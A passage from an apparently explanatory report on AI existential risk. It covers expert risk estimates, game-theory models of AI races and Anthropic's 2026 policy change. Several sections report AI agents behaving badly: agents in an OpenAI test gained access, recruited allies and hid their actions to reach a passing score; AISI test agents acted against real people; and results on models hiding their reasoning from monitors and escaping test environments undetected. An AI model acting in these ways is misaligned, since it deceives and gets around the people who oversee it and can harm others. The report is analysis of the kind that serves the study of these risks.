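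OpenAI described these actions as unintended by-products of the models' attempts to solve the tests. That explanation supports premise 2, because the company wanted a fair measurement and the agents pursued a passing score. It also supports premise 3, because the agents didn't need to be given a desire for power to gain access, recruit allies and try to hide what they had done in pursuit of that score.

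The incident is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The investigators described no plan to harm people or to take lasting control, and the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, though the company has an interest in that conclusion.

The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they wrote that the report noted any removals important to their conclusions.

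A similar failure happened that summer at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It had given agents internet access for a hacking test, and in a small number of runs they went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of its testing by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

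### Whether AI could defeat human opposition

Yudkowsky and Soares compare conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a strong chess program. A human player cannot predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. A superintelligence might steal money, break into computers, and pay or persuade people to act for it. It could also design weapons that people have not thought of.

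Chess is a poor model in one respect, because both sides start with equal pieces. Humans would start with the armies, the power stations and the off switches, while the AI would start as a program on someone else's hardware. Any weapon it designed would still have to be built, and laboratory work takes time and often fails. People would also have other AI systems on their side.

Those advantages may shrink before any conflict starts, because people give AI systems access and authority when it is convenient. Defensive AI systems might also share the attacker's faults if developers trained them the same way. In the July incident, agents running on two different OpenAI models took part in the same attack.

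The premise that a superintelligence would defeat humanity has the least direct evidence, because nobody can safely test it. Contests between humans and today's models show only how the gap between them is changing. But anyone who doubts that AI could win should also explain what would stop an AI that knows the plan against it.

### Whether anyone would stop in time

A company that knew its system might kill everyone would have strong reason not to release it. Premise 5 is therefore true only if developers miss the danger or release the system anyway, and competition may push them to do so. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems."

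Developers are more likely to miss the problem if they cannot see what their systems are doing. They now often use one AI model to watch another, checking its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report that AISI published on December 2, found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main results:

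- **Hidden reasoning:** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest that earlier models could solve this way.
- **Control over what they write:** Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to. They still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
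- **Escaping a test environment:** In the weakest of several simulated environments, 45 percent of the escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm. The figure for earlier models was below 15 percent.

The 45 percent figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 percent of the total. If the model refused equally often in every environment, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs in the weakest one. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor could see only the model's actions, not its reasoning. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. These results show that supervision is getting harder, but not how often models try to evade it in ordinary use.

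Smaller disasters might make governments step in before a larger one, but limiting who may use a finished model does not stop a company from building the next one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey, conducted in May and June 2026, the median AI expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, which shows that governments can act quickly.

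### How doubts about each premise change the result

The argument depends on all five of its premises, so its probability is the product of theirs, as long as the probability of each premise is estimated assuming the earlier ones are true. Someone who is 95 percent sure of each premise should be 77 percent sure of the conclusion. At 90 percent each, the result is 59 percent. At 80 percent it is 33 percent, and at 70 percent it is 17 percent, so a person can find every premise likely and still find the conclusion unlikely.

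Carlsmith divides the argument into six steps and asks about the period up to 2070. These were his estimates in 2021:

| Carlsmith's step | Chance, if the earlier steps hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and has advanced abilities | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
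| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total depends most on the chances that alignment is hard and that the damage grows into a full takeover. If each is 80 percent rather than 40, the total rises from about 5 percent to 21. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

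Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can also make the risk look too small. People are reluctant to assign 99 percent to anything, so an argument split into twenty steps will nearly always seem improbable. The premises may also be true or false together. For example, if AI advances very quickly, there is less time to solve alignment and a takeover is easier. Someone who treats the premises as unrelated will count the same doubt several times.

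Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of human extinction because they think a superintelligence built with current methods would almost inevitably have the wrong goals and defeat humanity. Their argument therefore leaves little room for uncertainty about premises 2 and 4. The evidence so far shows that misalignment happens and that developers can reduce it, which fits an estimate like Carlsmith's better than theirs.

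### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humanity could also lose control without an AI revolt. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people bargaining power, because they can strike, leave, or refuse to cooperate. If AI does nearly all the work, people lose that power, even if every law protecting them stays in place.

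Countries with large oil revenues offer a partial comparison. Their governments need less from their citizens and are often less accountable to them. Advanced AI could put most governments in this position.

Each step toward this outcome might be sensible. A company replaces its managers because AI is cheaper, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because AI is faster. Competitors then have to do the same. Each system could do exactly what its owner asks. None needs to seek power or defeat anyone, so doubts about premises 3 and 4 do not rule out the outcome.

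However, people would still own the companies and vote in elections, and they could tell their AI advisers to protect human interests. But ownership depends on courts and police, which AI might also be running by then, and most people own very little. Still, this route would take years and happen in plain view, so people would have more chances to reverse it than in a sudden takeover. The claim that the loss would be permanent is the weakest part of the argument.

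Each of the two routes adds to the total danger. If they were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 percent.

### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden superintelligence and argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until owners had redesigned buildings and working methods around them. They expect hospitals and banks to be slow to trust AI with important decisions too, which would give people time to find faults and write rules. They also distinguish intelligence from power, and think people can control AI by limiting the power they give it.

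AI will probably spread through much of the economy this way, but that gives less protection against a system running inside the company that built it. The agents in the July incident were in an internal test, and one of the two models involved had never been on sale.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found support for the ordinary-technology view among AI researchers. They invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take a survey in mid-2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk, 4 percent named alignment and control, and 11 percent named malicious use. Eighty-seven percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

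The survey question measured people's main worry, not how likely they thought extinction was, so researchers who worried most about something else may still have taken that risk seriously. The survey also predates the AI agents of 2026. It does show that extinction was not the main worry of most AI researchers in 2024, regardless of what the most quoted researchers were saying.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the whole argument is speculative and that a figure such as Hubinger's 10 percent sounds scientific although no data support it. The objection is right about the numbers, since insurers can calculate the risk of house fires because many houses have burned, but humanity has never gone extinct. However, a lack of data does not make a risk small, and nobody could gather such data in time to use it. It makes more sense to test the individual mechanisms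 on a small scale, as Langosco and AISI did, and to treat the overall percentages as rough summaries of opinion.

### What experts estimate

In the best-known survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

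Only about one in seven of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part in its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused because he thought the questions took existential risk for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others refused for the same reason, the survey would overstate how worried the field is. Who answers can greatly affect the result. When organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean answer was about 50 percent.

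In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. By 2030, the figures were 0.08 and 1 percent. Most such catastrophes would leave survivors, so the chance of extinction should be lower. The question does not cover a loss of control that kills few people.

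*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, another 2026 study, sounds more alarming than it is. Its panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed a million people or if it cost $100 billion, and a severe cyberattack might cost that much without killing anyone.

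Estimates of the risk vary widely. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* cites an earlier tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Excluding the highest and lowest 5 percent, their estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent. Some prominent researchers give higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

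AI models' answers vary much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models gave a median answer of 10 percent to the 2023 question, with nine-tenths of the answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The similarity adds little evidence, because the models learned from much the same human writing.

Informed people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, so no survey can establish the true figure. But many AI researchers put the risk at a few percent, which would be enough to matter even if Yudkowsky and Soares are badly wrong, since few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing.

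### Whether safety work could make the disaster worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that making AI safer might do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is four feet up, is certain to fall, and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so the fall might kill her instead of breaking a few bones. Safety work on AI could have the same effect if it prevents early failures and lets developers go on to build more powerful systems, whose first failure would be worse.

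Cappelen and colleagues assume in this argument that a serious failure, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen sooner or later. They doubt the optimistic reply that safety can improve faster than danger grows, because safety depends on fallible people and has to be nearly perfect, while causing damage requires no precision. Even if safety kept pace with danger, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

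A better reply is that whether it is good to prevent an early disaster depends on what would happen after it. Suppose an early disaster killed 100,000 people and frightened the world into giving up superintelligence for good. Preventing that disaster might have led to billions of deaths. But if developers paused for a year and started again, the 100,000 would have died and the final disaster would still lie ahead. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and then a city. They agree that saving the village is right if the later attacks will happen anyway, and they accept that the balance for AI is complicated.

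Cappelen and colleagues' argument therefore depends on early disasters teaching lasting lessons, and it would be reckless to let people die in the hope that they will. It also assumes that all safety work lets developers build more powerful systems before a failure, making the failure worse. Some safety work, such as AISI's tests, helps people judge how powerful systems have become and when to stop building more powerful ones. If developers did stop, they would prevent those worse failures. Cappelen and colleagues only briefly mention choosing not to build such systems, as a possible reply for others to explore, but that choice avoids the problem they raise.

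## Why developers and states race even when they fear the result

Several companies say they fear the AI models they are building, yet they keep building them, even though each could decline to. Greed or wishful thinking may explain some of this, but game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers an explanation that needs neither. People who all want to survive can each make a sensible choice and together cause a disaster.

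### Two games that are easy to confuse

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Two fishing crews sharing a lake are in this position if each earns more by overfishing, however much the other catches, but together they soon empty the lake. Promising to fish less doesn't solve the problem, because each crew gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain that the other crew will keep theirs.

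An assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, looks similar but has a different remedy. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, while either can catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who trusts the other to stay will stay too. A hunter who expects the other to leave should go after a hare. Staying together and both chasing hares are each a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing course alone. Confidence in each other is enough to keep the hunters at their posts without the threat of punishment.

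For AI, cooperating means developing carefully and defecting means racing. Observers disagree about which game this resembles. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) calls it a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in such games, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

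### A worked example

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or to race, with payoffs invented for illustration. If they survive, each gets 100 when both make the same choice. When only one races, the racer gets 150 and the careful rival gets 50. If a catastrophe kills them, both get 0. Each developer's expected payoff is its prize multiplied by the chance of survival, so a lone racer who faces a 25 percent risk of catastrophe can expect 0.75 × 150 = 112.5.

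| | Lower danger | Middle danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if both are careful | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Risk if one races | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| Risk if both race | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| Payoff to each if both are careful | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Payoff to a lone racer | 112.5 | 75 | 60 |
| Payoff to the lone racer's careful rival | 37.5 | 25 | 20 |
| Payoff to each if both race | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Best choice against a careful rival | Race | Be careful | Be careful |
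| Best choice against a racing rival | Race | Race | Be careful |

At the lower danger level, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Against a careful rival, a developer gets a payoff of 112.5 by racing and 95 by being careful. Against a rival that races, it gets 60 by racing and 37.5 by being careful. Both therefore race and get 60, with a 40 percent chance of death, although they could both have been careful and got 95, with a 5 percent chance of death.

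At the middle level of danger, the two rivals are in an assurance game. Each does better by being careful if the other is careful (95 rather than 75), and by racing if the other races (30 rather than 25). With these payoffs, being careful has the higher expected payoff once the chance that the other will be careful is above 20 percent, so even quite weak trust would be enough.

At the high danger level, a developer does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. If the rival races, the developer gets 20 by holding back and 15 by racing, because a second racer would add so much risk.

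The prizes are the same in all three columns, and only the risk changes. Developers have to act on the risk they believe in, so that belief determines which game they are playing. Their beliefs may also differ. Suppose one developer accepts the lower figures and the other accepts the middle ones. The first races whatever the other does. The second would prefer that both take care, but it knows the first will race, so it races too. If the middle figures are right, both now run a 70 percent risk because the first was too confident.

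The size of the winner's advantage also matters. If a lone racer got 125 and the careful rival 75, then at the lower risks, racing against a careful rival would yield 93.75, slightly less than the 95 from mutual care. The developers would be in an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither had become more afraid.

The payoffs in the table cover only the two developers, not the billions of people who would die with them. A choice that is rational for both developers may therefore be indefensible to everyone else.

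### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

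Less enmity always makes the race safer. So does a technology in which skill matters more than risk-taking, because teams then gain little by cutting corners. The effect of information is more surprising. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when enmity is 1 and the range of capabilities is twice the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
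|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has less reason to try. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to gamble. Adding teams usually raises the risk, because each is less likely to win by playing safe. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then lower the risk, because a weak and desperate team is less likely to come first. Halving the enmity would cut the 60 percent figure for five uninformed teams to 20 percent.

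The model covers only knowledge of what rivals can do, so it does not justify keeping everything secret. In an assurance game, players also need to know what their rivals are doing, especially whether they are being careful, which is why verification matters so much to any agreement. The model leaves out uncertainty about rivals' conduct because its teams cannot make agreements and all follow the equilibrium.

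It also assumes that the first AI settles everything, and it uses a single measure, enmity, for both dislike of a rival and fear of catastrophe. Enmity is how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster, so a government that dreads human extinction far more than losing to China would count as having low enmity, even if it disliked China intensely.

### When self-interest favors a moratorium

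Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May, treat the cost of catastrophe as a separate quantity. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either pauses or races toward superintelligence. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, while a pausing state that wins does so safely. Racing improves a state's chance of winning. A safe victory is worth 1, and the cost of catastrophe can be any multiple of that. Four combinations of stable choices can result:

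- **Preemption:** Both states race because they fear a rival's victory more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** Each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, as in an assurance game.
- **Subversion:** The frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.
- **Safe Harmony:** Both states pause, whatever the other does.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the boundaries between the cases. In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty the paper plots, both race if each thinks catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust case, and above 8.9 both pause unconditionally. If the winner's advantage falls by 30 percent, the boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence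 also lowers them, because a sprint is then less certain to succeed.

A state that is ahead has less reason to race than one that is behind. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time when both states made the same choice. It would then pause, whatever the laggard does, once catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The laggard would keep racing until catastrophe is 3.6 times as bad, because it has little chance of winning unless it takes the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency.

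A threshold of 1.6 seems low, since most people would think human extinction is far more than 1.6 times as bad as winning a technological contest is good. Yet Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is still limited, because governments act on the danger they perceive. They argue that this perception is growing, citing the open letters of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that November, and the safety institutes that followed. Much of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024, but by February 2026 Anthropic (2026) was describing a policy climate that had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Two of the seven researchers on Roussel's paper also work for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the October 2025 call for a ban.

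The model makes pausing more attractive than a real moratorium might be, because when both states pause, one of them still eventually gets superintelligence safely. A ban with no clear end would offer them less. The model also treats each state as a single rational player that moves once, although presidents face elections and a state that loses might continue its own project. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these last two simplifications.

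Other models reach different answers because they give the players different aims. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that each state wants to maximize its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. That formula leaves out catastrophe, so in this model no amount of danger could make either state hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, adds existential risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. A modeler who leaves survival out of the players' aims will therefore tend to find a prisoner's dilemma.

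### The Manhattan trap

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing extremely dangerous.

A state must avoid three dangers to gain anything from racing to superintelligence. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. The few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup easier.

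Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game. In their example, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts the text.) With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

A government that fears extinction might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. But an agreement could lower its estimate of the chance that China will build. If that estimate fell to 5 percent, the United States would stop by the same reasoning.

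The argument is weakest in its payoffs, which Katzke and Futerman choose to fit their account of the dangers. A leader who thinks the three dangers are small will assign different payoffs and may conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument works best against someone who believes that superintelligence would be powerful enough to end a rival's independence but easy for its owner to control.

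### Three ways to lose

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks for a state that races: a rival might overtake it, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI.

Nuclear powers are cautious about war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centers over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where tension is already high. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so both sides might think they were winning.

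In the worked example, at the lower danger level, even a moderate risk of war would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If any racing added a one-in-five chance of a war that left both sides with nothing, the lone racer's payoff would fall from 112.5 to 90, which is less than the 95 from mutual care.

Rendall and colleagues also point to the unilateralist's curse. When several actors judge a danger independently and any of them can go ahead, the least cautious one decides for everybody. But a single actor can also spread a solution. If one country learns how to align a superintelligence, it has a strong reason to tell the others, since it would suffer from their mistakes. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A state could share AI safety methods in the same way, without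 waiting for a treaty.

### Whether "race" is a misleading word

President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing too. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China, which would be odd if the United States were trying to win at all costs. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors are technology companies with an interest in avoiding regulation.

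Calling AI development a race can start one, because in an assurance game people race when they expect others to. A false report that China is racing could therefore lead others to race.

Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is not a government's, and public statements are poor evidence of what any government does in secret. Still, the announcement shows that the idea of a race is not entirely an American invention.

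"Race" describes the companies better than the countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, investors and staff, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. But even for companies, the word implies a finish line and a single winner, and nobody knows whether there will be either. If several companies reach superintelligence within months of each other and share the market, coming first may be worth much less than they think.

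### The case for staying ahead

Some people who take the danger seriously conclude that careful developers and countries should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead over China because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country two years ahead could spend one year on safety and still finish first. If it stopped now, a less careful rival would catch up and build the same technology. A company can make the same argument about its competitors.

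The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a leader that is further ahead takes more care. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 20 percent, and one that is 0.8 ahead chooses 80 percent.

But the lead in the model is random, while a real developer has to gain it by going faster. Suppose a developer is twelve months ahead and needs nine months for safety work. It can do the work and still finish first. If it speeds up to widen the gap, its rival may speed up too or steal its methods, and the lead may shrink to three months. Speeding up would also bring the dangerous moment closer for both.

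The leader must also be willing to use its lead for safety, and must recognize when to do so. There will nearly always be a reason to wait a little longer, and every developer can regard itself as the careful one. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China standing by while the United States pulls ahead, then accepting American terms. They also doubt that the present administration would use a lead for safety, since it has shown little concern for alignment.

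The argument is strongest when a developer or state is already ahead and has bound itself in advance to use its lead. It is much weaker as a reason to speed up.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if they outgrew its ability to make them safe. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that policy and dropped the commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic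 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same capabilities. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever really pause.

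The biggest change was the starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if rivals did not match them. The new one keeps existing safeguards but adds the most demanding ones only if rivals do the same or Anthropic is clearly ahead. This matters in an assurance game because each player watches the others for signs of what they will do. If two companies each wait for the other to go first, they may never reach the careful outcome, even if both would be willing to stay there once they reached it.

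The new policy does contain conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably advanced model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. This promise applies when Anthropic has what Aschenbrenner calls a healthy lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. A single careless competitor would release Anthropic from this second promise.

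The episode fits the models but is not a clean test of them. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the security it had envisaged might be impossible for any company to provide without government help. A company with investors to satisfy might have wanted to drop an expensive promise anyway. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but point out that a company that believes in it should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone.

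### The employees' statement of July 2026

Five months later, employees across the industry jointly made the same complaint in *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that competition gives every company and country a strong reason not to slow down alone as AI takes over AI research. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed it, as did Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

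The signatories asked for tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That helped them attract people who disagree about how near the danger is. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Nate Soares, who thinks extinction is nearly certain on the present course, complained that the wording was too soft. According to the same post, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of July 28, based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn. The statement is therefore evidence of what many senior people think, but reveals little about the views of most of their colleagues, who had not signed.

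It also leaves open which game the companies are playing. Players in a prisoner's dilemma and players in an assurance game would both sign a call for everyone to slow down together, because both would rather everyone be careful than everyone race. Once an agreement existed, a company in an assurance game would keep its word if it was sure its rivals had slowed, whereas a company in a prisoner's dilemma would secretly speed up unless penalties stopped it.

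The claim that no company can slow down alone is also a little too strong. Axios reports that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI remained one of the leading developers, so a company can evidently withstand a short pause after a frightening event. The competitive pressure that the employees describe applies more to a long pause that begins before anything has gone wrong, while rivals keep working.

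## The argument that advanced AI would lower other risks to survival

Some people who accept that superintelligence could end humanity believe that holding back is dangerous too, because other dangers it might remove would remain and everyone now alive would still grow old and die. If they are right, racing to build it would be easier to defend.

The strength of this argument depends on whose survival it concerns. The same calculation can support delaying advanced AI by thirty years if the concern is humanity's survival, but by only a few months if it is the survival of people alive today.

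### How likely humanity is to die out without advanced AI

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the main dangers one by one in *The Precipice* (2020). The table gives his figures for the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, as reported by McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*

| Source of danger | Chance in a century |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
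| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| AI | 1 in 10 |

If the dangers other than AI are independent, their combined risk is about 8.7 percent over the century, or 0.09 percent a year. That is close to the economist Nicholas Stern's often-cited figure of 0.1 percent a year, which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses as today's level of risk.

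The estimate for natural causes has the best evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, studied past natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species have lasted. They put the risk of human extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

No such record exists for human-made dangers. Nuclear weapons are about eighty years old, and nobody has released an engineered disease capable of killing everyone. More than half of the 8.7 percent comes from the rows for unforeseen and other human-made dangers, for which there can hardly be any evidence. Most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics.

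Forecasters also disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave nuclear war a 0.55 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and engineered diseases a 1 percent chance. The median superforecaster's estimates were 0.074 percent and 0.01 percent. The two groups argued for months and hardly changed each other's minds. Neither group is necessarily good at predicting events that have never happened.

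Some of these dangers also depend on AI. A chatbot that could help a terrorist design a virus would raise the risk of an engineered pandemic, and stopping AI development at today's level would leave that chatbot in use. But if people stopped before AI became good enough to help, the risk might stay lower than Ord's figure. A background risk of 0.1 percent a year is therefore a reasonable assumption for calculations, but it has not been measured.

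### Background risk and transition risk

Background risk builds up for as long as people are exposed to it, while transition risk comes all at once. A family living under an unstable cliff faces a small risk every night. Moving away along a damaged mountain road is much more dangerous than any single night, but they make the trip only once. If they wait for repairs, the trip becomes safer, but they spend more nights under the cliff. Developing superintelligence is like taking that road if it could free humanity from the other dangers.

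Applying this reasoning to AI, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. By Ord's estimates, natural causes, nuclear war and environmental damage together add only about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, roughly 1/300 of what a year of research would remove. If those were the only other dangers, humanity should wait to build superintelligence while the research continues.

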